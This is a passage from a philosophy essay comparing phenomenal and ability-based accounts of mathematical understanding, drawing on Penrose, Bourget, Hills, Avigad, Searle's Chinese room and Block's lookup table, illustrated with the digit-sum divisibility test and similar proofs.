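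It's also unclear which kind of consciousness Penrose means by "awareness". If he means access-consciousness, both of his claims are easy to accept, since nobody understands why a rule works if they can't use the reason in their thinking. But McCarthy's proposed program would then be aware too, which Penrose denies. In his 1996 reply to critics, Penrose groups awareness with "the vexed issue of qualia", the felt qualities of experiences, so he seems to mean phenomenal consciousness. Both claims then need an argument that doesn't rely on the obvious usefulness of access-consciousness.

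McDermott complained that Penrose uses one word for insight, awareness and free will. Penrose thinks the three belong together. He describes free will as the active side of consciousness and awareness as the passive side, and says that understanding "fits somewhere between the two". He thinks anything that helps explain how a physical system can understand must also shed some light on free will and qualia. He concentrated on understanding because it is more tangible than the other two and can be observed in behaviour. For example, William Hartston and David Norwood composed chess problems, some meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. Penrose reports that the results separated people from computers almost completely.

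That is good evidence that people and the chess programs of the time solved problems in different ways. It doesn't show that experience made the difference, and it has no obvious bearing on free will, so McDermott's complaint seems fair. The three may be connected, but evidence about one isn't automatically evidence about the others.

### An argument without Gödel

Robert Hadley tried to support conclusions like Penrose's without relying on Gödel or Turing, in *The essential role of consciousness in mathematical cognition* (2010). The argument has roughly this form:

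1. People have concepts of countable and uncountable infinity, and they understand a certain proof that relies on geometry.
2. Having such concepts as people have them, and understanding the proof as people do, requires conscious apprehension of the subject matter.
3. Computation doesn't by itself guarantee consciousness. If a computational agent became conscious, its consciousness would be at best a contingent side-effect of the underlying processes.
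4. So computation alone isn't enough for human-like mathematical understanding.

Hadley isn't claiming that computers can never be conscious, only that a computational agent without awareness would lack part of what human mathematicians have.

The argument depends on the second premise. An infinite collection is countable if its members can be put in a list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. The even numbers are countable, but Georg Cantor showed that the endless sequences of 0s and 1s are not. Given any list of these sequences, we can construct a sequence that differs from the first sequence on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new sequence isn't on the list. Penrose's argument about C(k, k) uses a version of the same trick.

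A program can prove Cantor's theorem from the axioms of set theory, but this may not give it the concept of an uncountable collection. The logician Thoralf Skolem showed that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, some countable collection of objects satisfies all of them, and therefore also satisfies the theorem that uncountable sets exist. The axioms therefore don't determine what "uncountable" means, and a program that only derives consequences from them has no other source for the word's meaning.

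However, it's hard to see how experience would help. Nobody has experienced uncountably many things. A person who thinks through Cantor's argument might picture a few rows of digits followed by dots, and that picture fits a countable collection just as well. If people can think about uncountable collections, something other than what they picture must explain how.

The claim about geometry is more plausible, since people often follow geometrical proofs by picturing them. The hexagonal numbers are a good test. Each one counts the balls in a layer of a cube, and the proof relies on seeing that no ball in the layer hides another from someone looking straight down the cube's diagonal. A program could establish this without a picture. It could give each ball three coordinates, counting from 0 at the corner where the layer's three faces meet. No coordinate is negative, and every ball in the layer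 has at least one coordinate equal to 0, so each ball's smallest coordinate is 0. One ball hides another only if adding the same number to all three coordinates of one gives the coordinates of the other. Since the smallest coordinate of both is 0, that number must be 0, and they are the same ball.

Hadley could reply that this isn't *human-like* comprehension. If "human-like" includes a person's experience of picturing the cube, the second premise is true only by definition. If it doesn't, Hadley needs to identify something about the proof that the program can't get from the coordinates.

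### Seeing that something must be true

René Descartes's *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in about 1628, gives a classic account of what a person has that a mere checker of steps lacks. He defines intuition as what a clear and attentive mind conceives so easily and distinctly that there is no room for doubt. For example, everyone can intuit that a triangle has just three sides. Deduction is inferring what follows necessarily from things already known with certainty.

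Descartes thought that deduction depends on intuition. To deduce that 2 + 2 = 3 + 1, a person must intuit that 2 + 2 is 4 and that 3 + 1 is 4. They must also intuit that the conclusion follows from these two facts, so having a rule that permits the step isn't enough.

Long deductions are a problem for this view because nobody can keep every step in mind at once. Someone who reaches the last line of a long proof has to rely on remembering that the earlier lines were correct. Descartes recommended going through the steps repeatedly, faster each time, until one relies on almost no memory and seems to have the whole argument in mind at once.

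Running through the steps quickly might help a pupil who has checked each line of the proof about remainders but doesn't see why the digit-sum test works. The pupil needs to notice that one step, the fact that ten leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, explains the rest. Going quickly can make this easier to notice, but it might only make the pupil faster at reciting the proof.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour defended a modern version of intuition, which he called "rational insight", in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). One of his examples is that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. Someone who understands this claim and thinks about it seems to see directly that it must be true, without examining many objects or consulting a rule about colour words. BonJour accepted that such insights can be mistaken. If Frege's axioms seemed evident to him before Russell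 found the contradiction in them, then his insight was mistaken. But BonJour argued that an apparent insight still gives a person a reason for belief, and that further reflection can often correct the mistakes. He also argued that without insight nobody could be justified in drawing any conclusion from any premises, which raises the question of whether every rule needs a reason behind it.

Both accounts use "seeing" as a metaphor, which needn't stand for an experience. Elijah Chudnoff argues in his book *Intuition* (2013) that it does stand for one. On his account, when a person has an intuition, a proposition seems true to them and they also seem to be aware of something that makes it true. One of his examples is that circles are symmetrical about their diameters. A person can imagine folding a circle along a diameter and see the two halves meet. Their experience then includes the circle's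 shape as well as the thought that the claim is true. Someone with a strong hunch has the same thought without the experience of the shape.

This fits the digit-sum test well. A pupil who has used the test a thousand times may find it obvious that it works. But unlike someone who thinks of 4,572 as multiples of 999, 99 and 9 plus the sum of its digits, the pupil doesn't seem to be aware of anything that makes it work.

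The weakness is that someone can seem to be aware of a truth-maker that isn't there. Many people are convinced that 0.999… is slightly less than 1 because they imagine a tiny gap between the two, but there is no gap. So the experience Chudnoff describes can't be all there is to seeing why something is true, though it could still be a necessary part.

David Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, calls Chudnoff's theory of intuition the closest thing to his own theory of grasping. But he distinguishes grasping from intuition, because people grasp many propositions without intuiting that they are true. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is easy to grasp, but nobody can intuit that it is true. If someone disproved it tomorrow, people who grasp it now wouldn't have to say that they had never grasped it.

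### Believing without grasping

The vision scientist Knut Nordby saw no colours. He knew a great deal about the physics of colour and how the eye works, but said that none of it could help him "to understand the true nature of colours". Bourget thinks that such a person can ask for a red shirt and want a red one, and can believe and even know that ripe tomatoes are red, but doesn't grasp that they are red.

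Bourget gives several other examples of people who believe something without grasping it. The Sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's. A pupil can learn this figure easily but gets a better grasp of it by picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. Almost no one fully grasps what a four-dimensional cube is, even if they can reason about it by analogy with an ordinary cube. Someone may go through every step of a proof, and know from a trusted friend that the conclusion follows, but not see how it follows until they have repeated the steps many times.

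Most people can see at once that 7 × 100 = 700. In binary notation the same fact is 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, which is much less obvious even to someone who knows binary well. Bourget argues that if people grasped the numbers themselves, the fact would be equally obvious in both notations. He concludes that with large numbers people mostly grasp only the numerals and some rules for handling them. The rules let them imitate someone who grasps the numbers.

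This conclusion is striking because it means that even a good mathematician does a lot of arithmetic by following rules. But the comparison may prove less than he thinks. A person might grasp a number and still find some facts about it easier to see in one notation, just as someone who knows a city well can find one map of it easier to read than another. A person can also see why the digit-sum test works for every number without grasping how large any particular number is.

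### The case against the inferential theory

Bourget compares two explanations of these examples. On the inferential theory, a person grasps a proposition to the extent that their thought of it has the right connections to their other thoughts and intentions. Most theories that treat understanding as an ability are versions of the inferential theory. On the phenomenal theory, which he defends, grasping is a matter of phenomenal consciousness. He raises four objections to the inferential theory.

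It's hard to say which inferences count toward grasping a proposition. If we measure people's grasp by the share of a proposition's consequences they can draw, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero, because every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a human brain can draw only finitely many of them. If we instead count the inferences that a perfectly rational person would draw, everyone fully grasps whatever they can think about.

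Making the right inferences also seems to be neither sufficient nor necessary for grasping. Bourget can infer many things from the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres, including that he couldn't eat the Sun and that it would make a bad tennis ball, but he still doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is. A colour-blind scientist might draw more correct conclusions about colours than most people who see them. Conversely, Bourget says that someone looking at a sheet of paper grasps its shape perfectly even if they can't work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.

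His next objection is that the theory makes some good explanations circular. He imagines a smoker, Jane, who has known all the health statistics for years. When a colleague gets lung cancer, Jane finally grasps the danger and quits. Saying that she quit because she grasped the danger seems informative. But if grasping it is just being disposed to act on what she already believed, the explanation is only that she became disposed to act because she became disposed to act.

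Finally, he argues that the theory doesn't fit the examples, because a person who sees red for the first time grasps much more than before but can make few new inferences.

The objection about which inferences count is the easiest to answer when the question is why a rule works. An ability theorist doesn't have to count every consequence of "ten is one more than nine". They can ask whether the person can use it to explain the digit-sum test for 9, find the test for 7 in base 8, and say why the plain digit sum fails for 7 in base ten. They can also answer the objection about circularity, because a person's ability to find new tests presumably depends on how they represent place values, and that representation can explain the ability without being conscious.

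The colour examples are the strongest part of Bourget's case, but it isn't clear how far they extend. Redness is something people experience, so naturally somebody who has never experienced it is missing something. The fact that every power of ten is one more than a string of nines isn't something people experience in that way. The person who sees why the test works does gain new inferences, and these are a large part of what we were looking for. Bourget says the role of experience is less clear in the example of the proof, though he thinks something changes in experience when the parts "snap together".

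### The phenomenal theory

In the theory's original form, to grasp a proposition at a particular moment is to have a phenomenally conscious experience with that proposition as its content. The content of an experience is what it presents to the person. For example, the experience of looking at a keyboard presents a silvery rectangle covered in small white squares. Bourget thinks experiences can also present more abstract things, including some that occur in thought.

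He applies this to the opaque proof. The person has to bring the relation between the premises and the conclusion into consciousness. This is difficult because they have to hold all the relevant symbols and rules there together, but it becomes possible with practice. On this theory, Descartes was right to advise running through a proof until it seems present all at once.

In the original theory, a person either grasps a proposition fully or doesn't grasp it at all. Bourget suggested that when people seem to grasp a proposition partly, they fully grasp a similar but simpler one. Someone who pictures the basketball and the apple seed might grasp only that the Sun is *that much* bigger than the Earth.

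In a later paper, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget allows grasp to be partial. Something is a constituent of a proposition if nobody could experience the proposition without also experiencing that thing. For example, nobody can experience a square next to a circle without experiencing squareness. A thought grasps a proposition more completely the more it is made up of experiences of the proposition's constituents, or of close approximations to them. These experiences must be part of what gives the thought its content, and not just occur while the person is thinking it.

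The revised theory does better with abstract reasoning. Bourget gives the example of Sue, a philosophy student who can state the definition of supervenience, which is that one kind of fact *supervenes* on another if no two possible worlds differ in the first without differing in the second. Her teacher asks whether, if there is a god that exists necessarily, its existence supervenes on the number of stars. Sue can't work out the answer. Years later, she can work out that it does, because the god would exist in every possible world, so no two worlds would differ in whether it exists.

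On Bourget's account, Sue reasons in inner speech and experiences the logical structure of the claim, though she has no experience of a god and probably doesn't picture any stars. Someone who sees why modus ponens preserves truth presumably does something similar. They grasp how A and B are related, so they don't need to picture anything in particular for either statement.

He is confident that people can experience something as a cause, a danger or a living thing, at least in a loose sense, but not as an electron, a contract or a galaxy. As a rough guide, he suggests that people can experience the kinds of things their prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. On this view, most abstract mathematics is beyond anyone's full grasp. This is a problem for Hadley's example of infinity, since human mathematicians probably don't fully grasp uncountable collections either.

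Bourget says that a partial grasp may be complete enough for a particular purpose, so his view need not have the odd consequence that nobody can see why a theorem is true without fully grasping everything it is about. For example, nobody can picture the number of steps in the Goodstein sequence that starts from 4, but the three multipliers are easy to keep in mind, and they show that the sequence must reach 0.

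In *Grasping*, a draft of a book, Bourget (2021) is more conciliatory about reasoning. He accepts that one kind of grasp consists in being able to reason well with a proposition, but argues that it depends on phenomenal grasp. He calls consciousness the "CPU of the mind", where people do their most important thinking. He holds that much ordinary thought takes place outside consciousness, without grasp, and thinks this is consistent with the evidence for unconscious reasoning.

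Other philosophers who connect grasp with experience disagree about what kind of experience grasping requires. Michaela McSweeney, whose view Bourget counts as related to his own, gives imagination a central role and argues that metaphysics is essentially imaginative and aims at understanding. El-Shazly holds that only perceptual experience is sufficient for grasping. Bourget thinks that imagining a colour is as good as seeing it, except for shades too specific for anyone to imagine exactly. His view is more promising for mathematics, since a person can understand why consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square without looking at anything.

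### Sleep, practice and the experience of thinking

A mathematician who understands the proof of Goodstein's theorem still understands it while asleep, when they may have no experiences or be dreaming about something else. If grasp is an experience, it seems that they should lose it every night.

Bourget replies that "grasp" can refer to a momentary event or to a lasting state, which is like believing that monkeys like bananas while not thinking about it. The lasting state is a disposition to have the momentary experiences when they are needed. His later account also requires this disposition to be part of what gives the person's thought its content, because someone might be able to experience a proposition but do so only when trying to think about something else.

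This is a good answer to the objection, but it brings the theory closer to the rival ability view. It implies that the sleeping mathematician understands the theorem because of something they could do on waking. An ability theorist would agree, but would ask why being able to have a certain experience matters more than being able to explain the proof or adapt it to a new problem.

Students often come to understand mathematics only after doing many exercises, which suggests that understanding it consists in being good at drawing the right conclusions. Bourget thinks that the exercises let students solve problems by handling symbols without grasping what they mean, and also teach students to call up helpful experiences. For example, a student might learn to project a vector from a space with many dimensions onto a plane and picture the result as an arrow. This is plausible for vectors, but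 it's less clear what a student of logic learns to picture, though Bourget can again say that they learn to experience the structure of sentences.

The theory also requires experiences of thinking that are distinct from mental images, inner speech and emotions, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Galen Strawson asked his readers to imagine two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands French. They hear the same sounds, yet their experiences seem to differ. If so, understanding a sentence adds something to experience.

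Sceptics can explain the difference in other ways. The French speaker hears where one word ends and the next begins, forms images of what the newsreader describes, and feels worried or amused. None of this is an experience of the meaning itself. Similarly, someone who suddenly understands a proof might notice only relief, a faint picture and a few words.

Bourget answers that people may fail to notice most of their experiences of thinking. To report an experience, a person needs memory, language and attention to be connected to it in the right way, and making these connections takes effort. The brain uses thoughts mainly to deal with the world, so attending to the thoughts themselves has little benefit. He admits that this explanation is speculative.

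Unnoticed experiences are possible, but relying on them weakens one of Bourget's reasons for preferring his theory. He argues that there is something it is like to suddenly grasp an idea, but nothing it is like to gain a new ability to draw inferences. This argument depends on what people notice about their own minds. If they often fail to notice the relevant experiences, then what they do notice when they finally see the point of a proof is weak evidence about what grasping it consists in.

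People can also feel strongly that they understand when they understand nothing. Bourget has a better reply to this objection. In his theory, a person grasps a proposition by experiencing it, which is different from having a general feeling of understanding. A pupil can have either the grasp or the feeling without the other.

An objection that Bourget credits to Andrew Lee is harder to answer. Suppose someone has exactly the same experiences as an expert when thinking about knowledge, but consistently reasons as though people could know things that are false. This person doesn't seem to grasp what knowledge is. Bourget replies that if knowledge is too abstract to experience fully, the expert's advantage is that they are disposed to connect it with experiences of truth and justification. If people can experience it fully, he argues, then the confused person does grasp it, despite their mistakes.

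The second half of this reply is hard to accept, at least when what is grasped is a reason. Suppose a pupil has every experience that goes with seeing why the digit-sum test works for 9, but then concludes that it must work for 7 as well. Most teachers would say that the pupil hasn't understood. The first half doesn't have this problem, but it explains the difference between the expert and the confused person by dispositions that Bourget himself describes as "inference-like".

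### The unconscious duplicate

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a hypothetical being that is identical to a person atom for atom but has no experiences. A zombie copy of a mathematician would do everything the mathematician does, since its brain and muscles would work the same way. If someone asked it why the digit-sum test works, it would say that ten is one more than nine. It would also find the test for 7 in base 8 and write out a proof of Goodstein's theorem.

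If grasping is an experience, this copy grasps nothing because it has no experiences, yet it proves the same theorems. So experience seems to make no difference to mathematics, and Penrose's claim that consciousness has effects looks doubtful.

Penrose can reply that there couldn't be such a copy. He thinks brains produce consciousness through the same physical laws that apply everywhere else, so an exact physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious too. A computer simulation of the mathematician wouldn't be an exact copy, and he argues that it wouldn't prove the same theorems, because the brain does something that no computation can reproduce.

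The reply about the simulation depends on the Gödelian argument. If that argument fails, a computer might reproduce everything the mathematician writes and says. In the 1996 reply, Penrose said the normal scientific attitude is to focus on what people can observe from outside. A scientist with this attitude would suspect that a system with all the outward effects of consciousness was conscious. So without the Gödelian argument, his own account of scientific practice gives some reason to think the simulated mathematician is aware.

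Bourget has a reply that doesn't depend on Gödel. Critics say that language processing accounts for what happens in a case like Sue's, and that the same processing could happen unconsciously. He agrees that we can imagine this, but he is asking how people actually reason. When Sue works out the answer, her reasoning takes place in conscious inner speech. Experience might be identical to certain brain activity or tied to it by laws of nature. Either way, nobody could remove the experience and leave the process intact. To suppose otherwise is to assume that consciousness has no effects, which is what the example was supposed to show.

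He makes a similar point about AI models that give humanlike answers. Even if the models have no experiences, it doesn't follow that experience plays no part in human reasoning. The models have no calcium ions either, and nobody concludes from this that calcium ions do nothing in neurons.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the zombie proves consciousness useless, but it defends a weaker claim than Penrose's about "understanding". Experience may well be how people come to see why a rule works, but a different kind of system might do so by other means, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings as birds do.

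Bourget would say that a different kind of system doesn't grasp anything, however well it performs. He uses "grasping" for whatever natural feature the human examples have in common, as biologists use "fish" for a natural kind that excludes whales. It therefore doesn't matter what people would naturally say about a machine. That is a reasonable way to use a word when the aim is to find out how human thought works. It also means that the word's normal sense, which Penrose relied on, can't settle whether a machine grasps anything. And if the human examples turned out to share a way of representing reasons that doesn't have to be conscious, Bourget's method would count an unconscious system that represented reasons that way as grasping them.

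Someone might still argue that the duplicate has no *reason* to believe what it proves. Bourget reports that Declan Smithies argues from blindsight that only phenomenally conscious content can give a person a reason that justifies a belief. BonJour's account of insight could lead to a similar conclusion. The duplicate would write "because ten is one more than nine", but nothing would strike it as having to be true.

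Block's superblindsighter makes this less convincing. Once he has found that his judgements about his blind side are reliable, he seems to have as good a reason to believe them as anyone has. A defender of Smithies therefore has to explain what experience adds when the duplicate can already state the reason, check it, and use it to correct a mistake. The case doesn't show that a being with no experiences at all could have reasons, though, because the superblindsighter's thoughts are still conscious.

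## The view that understanding why is an ability

The main rival to Bourget's theory is the view that understanding why something is true means being able to do certain things with the reason. Someone who understands why the digit-sum test works can explain it, defend it and find other tests like it. On this view, anyone who can do enough of these things understands why the test works, whatever they experience at the time.

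### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills describes grasping a reason as having it under your control. *The Mark of Understanding* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2021) quotes her list of what people can do when they understand why p is true, where q is the reason. In the table, p is the fact that the digit-sum test works for 9, and q is the fact that every power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9.

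| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Listen to a teacher split 4,572 into strings of nines and a digit sum, and see why only the digit sum matters |
| Explain why p in your own words | Tell a friend that if nine people share out a thousand, a hundred or ten coins equally, one coin is always left over |
| Conclude that p from q | Work out from the fact about powers of ten that the digit sum tests for 9 |
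| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Work out from "a hundred is one more than 99" that adding the digits in pairs tests for 99 |
| Given p, find the right explanation | Pick out the fact about powers of ten, and not the fact that 9 is a square number |
| Given a similar fact, find the right explanation | On hearing that adding the digits in threes tests for 37, notice that 999 is 27 × 37 |

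For example, adding the digits of 4,554 in pairs gives 45 + 54 = 99, and 4,554 is 46 × 99. Adding the digits of 4,551 in threes, starting from the right, gives 551 + 4 = 555, which is 15 × 37, and 4,551 is 123 × 37.

The similar cases matter most, because a pupil who has memorised a good explanation can recite it and perhaps reword it, but memorising it won't help with 99. Hills says that, besides believing that q is the reason why p, the person must be able to treat q as the reason, which means using it to draw conclusions and give explanations.

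Stephen Grimm, following James Woodward, describes the central ability as answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Daniel Wilkenfeld objects that this doesn't suit mathematics, where things couldn't have been different. For example, there is no answer to what would happen if ten weren't one more than nine. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that people can change the question without supposing anything impossible. Someone who knows why the square root of 2 is irrational can ask about the square root of 3, and someone who understands the divisibility test for 9 can ask about 99.

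### Taking someone's word for it

A reliable teacher might tell a pupil that the digit-sum test works because ten is one more than nine. The pupil then seems to know the reason, but may still have no idea how to find a test for 99. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a young child whose parent says that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child knows that the wiring was the cause but doesn't understand how wiring could start a fire.

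The ability account explains this easily. People can acquire a belief by trusting what someone says, but they rarely acquire an ability that way. For example, nobody learns to juggle from a description. Pritchard compares understanding to an archer's hitting the target, because it has to be a success due mainly to the person's own ability. A belief taken from an expert is due mainly to the expert.

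One reply is that the pupil hasn't heard enough. "Because ten is one more than nine" leaves out most of the explanation. The teacher could add the steps about strings of nines, and the pupil could learn each of them by testimony too. Kareem Khalifa's view fits this reply. He thinks that understanding requires true beliefs about what explains what, reached by reliable cognitive abilities such as comparing explanations. *Understanding not know how* (2018) accepts that understanding why consists partly in abilities, but argues that they are the kind people use in ordinary knowledge of facts and are unlike practical know-how. If so, the abilities give no reason to think that understanding why differs in kind from knowing that something is so.

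This reply is right that the pupil needs more information. But a pupil could believe every line of the full explanation on the teacher's authority and still not connect the lines. Telling the pupil "these facts together explain the test" adds one more belief and may not help.

Another reply is that testimony often does produce understanding. A mathematician who wonders why adding a number's three-digit groups tests for divisibility by 37 may need to hear only that 999 is 27 × 37. Hills can agree, because following someone else's explanation is one of the abilities she lists. The mathematician isn't relying only on the speaker's word, since she already has the ability to check the multiplication and see what follows from it.

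Ordinary testimony also requires something from the listener. A child who doesn't know what "divisible" means can't learn that 4,572 is divisible by 9 just by hearing the sentence. So passing on knowledge and passing on understanding may differ only in degree, with understanding requiring much more of the listener. The difference is still large in practice, as it was for the student who took a logician's word that a formal system was sound.

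### Checking a proof and understanding it

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step follows the rules. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes his answer that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Readers don't think they have understood a proof if its steps seem arbitrary, and not the work of "an intelligence constantly conscious of the end to be attained".

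Avigad gives an example with two proofs of the same theorem. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 is 2² + 1², that 13 is 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. One proof is a line of algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out both sides and confirm that they are equal. But this doesn't explain how anyone thought of ac − bd.

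The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The *norm* of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi), which equals a² + b². So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms of these numbers. A correct calculation stays correct if we replace i by −i throughout, and it follows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. To write 65 as a sum of two squares, we can therefore multiply a number with norm 5 by a number with norm 13:

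(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

The first product gives 4² + 7² and the second gives 8² + 1², the two sums Diophantus found. The term ac − bd is the part of (a + bi)(c + di) that doesn't contain i.

A reader who understands this proof can also adapt it. Replacing i with the square root of −2 shows that if two numbers each have the form a² + 2b², so does their product. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1², 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

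Avigad says that the second proof gives even experienced mathematicians a warm feeling, which suggests that something here needs explaining. He explains it in terms of what people can do. On his account, mathematical knowledge is the stock of definitions, theorems and proofs available to someone, and understanding lets them use and add to that stock. At each point in a proof there are too many possible next steps to try them all, and understanding guides the choice. So understanding a proof includes being able to discover it and others like it.

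In 2008 he had listed some of the abilities involved, and Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reproduce the list. Someone who understands the proof about remainders, for instance, can:

- answer a sceptic who doubts that every power of ten leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9
- give an overview of the proof, and say which step is the important one and which are routine
- explain why a step is a natural one to take
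- say where the proof needs the fact that ten leaves remainder 1, and give a case that goes wrong without it, such as the divisor 7
- suggest a more general result.

A pupil who has only checked each line of a proof can do part of the first item. Poincaré's demand to know why the steps come in that order is close to the third.

Avigad thinks a theory of mathematical understanding can describe these abilities without saying how they are implemented. Such a theory can apply to a student, a research community, a program that follows explicit logical rules or a neural network. On this view, a machine that found the proof that uses norms and then adapted it to numbers of the form a² + 2b² would give the same kind of evidence of understanding as a person who did so.

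### Judging by performance

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove go further and argue that claims about understanding always come down to claims about what someone would do. On their account, a person understands something if they have enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context. These abilities vary from field to field, so they don't think any single list of them is complete.

One of their examples is Euclid. Nobody can look into his mind, but people don't usually take this as a reason to doubt that he understood geometry. If understanding were a mental state, we would have to infer from his writing that he had it. We would also have to decide which mental states counted as understanding, and we would do this by asking what they enabled people to do. If an extremely competent mathematician turned out to have quite different mental states from everyone else, we would conclude that there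 was more than one way to understand.

The point about Euclid shows only that abilities are our evidence for understanding. Doctors recognised malaria by its fevers before they knew about the parasite, but malaria isn't a fever, and a doctor who finds no parasite will say that a patient with the right kind of fever doesn't have malaria. The competent mathematician is a better example for the ability view, because it's much harder to think of a reason to say that a person with the full range of abilities doesn't understand.

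Linda Zagzebski disagrees with this approach. She argues that understanding has to be consciously transparent, so that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove answer that this asks too much. Mathematicians can produce and recognise proofs, yet find it very hard to say what makes something a proof. The mathematician Reuben Hersh said that students learn what a proof is by watching their professors. It would be odd to conclude that mathematicians don't understand what a proof is. Someone who can't put their understanding into words is better seen as lacking one valuable ability among many.

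A more obvious objection is that a person can get the right answer without understanding, through luck, memory or blindly following a rule. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that these fail as soon as the questions change. The boy whom Skemp taught got the right answer when he multiplied decimals, but went wrong when he divided them. A different kind of problem was enough to show that he didn't understand the rule, without looking inside his mind.

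Suppose a program prints a correct proof that the digit-sum test works. This wouldn't satisfy Poincaré's readers unless they could also see what the steps were for, which a program that only checked proofs couldn't explain. Hills's list would require the program to explain the test and to deal with cases like 99 and 37. Avigad would look for the ability to find such proofs and to tell the important step from the routine ones. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove would also look at whether the program could recover from a mistake, teach the test to someone else and criticise a bad argument for it. They treat understanding as a matter of degree, so a failure would lower their estimate of the program's understanding, though not necessarily to zero. They even think a calculator differs from a mathematician only in degree, since it has a few narrow abilities where a mathematician has many connected ones.

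### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against judging understanding by performance is Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass Chinese writing into the room. The person looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other shapes. The instructions are so good that the people outside think there is a Chinese speaker in the room.

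Suppose someone outside asks, in Chinese, why the digit-sum test works. The person inside sends out an excellent explanation and, when asked for more, the tests for 99 and 37, but has no idea that the conversation is about numbers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding. Computers apply rules to strings of symbols, and these rules don't give them the symbols' meaning. His broader conclusion is that the mind isn't a computational system and must come from biological processes.

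The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the *systems reply*, which says that the whole system understands Chinese, not the person, who is only one part of it along with the instructions and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work in their head. The system would then consist only of the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

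An ability theorist can agree with Searle that the person in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. The person can't tell us in English what the conversation was about. If they receive a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, they will write a suitable reply but won't leave. So they lack many of the abilities that a Chinese speaker has, and we can see this without knowing anything about their experiences.

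It is harder to agree with Searle about the system. After memorising the instructions, the person has two barely connected sets of abilities, one they use in English and one they use by following the instructions. A defender of the systems reply can say that two systems now share one brain, and that asking questions in English tests only one of them. Similarly, a clerk could memorise a chess program and work through it by hand without knowing that its numbers stand for pieces. The clerk wouldn't know how to play chess, but the procedure would produce good chess.

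Searle's argument therefore depends on his claim that rules for symbols can't provide meaning, which the room illustrates more than it proves. Ability theorists have to say that using symbols in the right ways, perhaps together with seeing and handling the things they stand for, is enough for meaning. This is fairly plausible for number words, because so much of what we do with them is counting and calculating. It is less plausible for a word like "red" if the system has never had contact with colours. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras, but he replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

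Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, uses Searle's Chinese room argument to claim that computation can't understand anything. But Bishop also describes genuine understanding as being able to "seamlessly apply knowledge from one domain into another", an ability we can test. Bishop may think that no computer will have this ability, but the Chinese room doesn't support that prediction, because the system in it performs perfectly.

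### Does grasping explain the abilities?

Some philosophers who think grasping is a conscious experience raise a different objection, similar to Bourget's point about Jane, the smoker. If a pupil can find the test for 99 *because* she has grasped why the test for 9 works, her grasp can't consist in that ability, since nothing explains itself.

Hills doesn't have to deny this. She favours the view that the abilities are part of what understanding is, but leaves open that understanding gives rise to them.

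Someone who thinks understanding consists entirely of abilities can reply that one ability often explains another. Avigad points out that being able to add long numbers depends on being able to add single digits and keep track of place value. Similarly, the pupil can find the test for 99 because she can already split a number into multiples of 9 and a remainder. Saying she succeeded because she grasped the reason is then informative, because it explains her new success by something she could already do.

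We can still ask what explains that more basic ability. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove allow talk of mental states, but only as hypotheses that sum up what we observe. This is the least convincing part of their account, because something in the pupil's brain presumably explains why she gets both 99 and 37 right, and a summary of her answers wouldn't. Avigad is more willing to look for such explanations. He says his approach is closer to theories about mental representations than to theories that describe only behaviour, though he doesn't think we can separate representations from the processes that use them.

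So the objection gives a good reason to think that understanding involves more than outward behaviour. It doesn't show that the extra part is an experience, since it could instead be an unconscious representation of place value.

### A table with every answer

In 1981 Block described a machine that stores a table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It chooses each reply by looking up the whole conversation so far. The table could include explanations of the digit-sum test, answers to sceptics and the tests for 99 and 37. The machine could even appear to learn, because if someone made up a new way of writing numbers and explained it, the table would already contain a suitable reply. No conversation within the length limit would reveal that the machine was only looking up its replies.

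Abilities without a fixed limit do rule out a table. The digit-sum test works for numbers of any length. A table that listed the answer for every number of up to 100 digits would need 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80), and it would have no entry for a number with 101 digits. Nobody could add up a trillion trillion digits, but someone who knows the rule can test longer numbers if they have more time and paper. A table can cover longer numbers only if somebody adds more answers, and as Penrose pointed out about stored answers, that person has to know what to write.

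Delarivière and Van Kerkhove can use this difference because they define abilities by what someone would do in a range of circumstances. But they say that context determines which circumstances matter. If only conversations that fit into a human lifetime matter, a large enough table has all the abilities, and they would have to accept that it understands.

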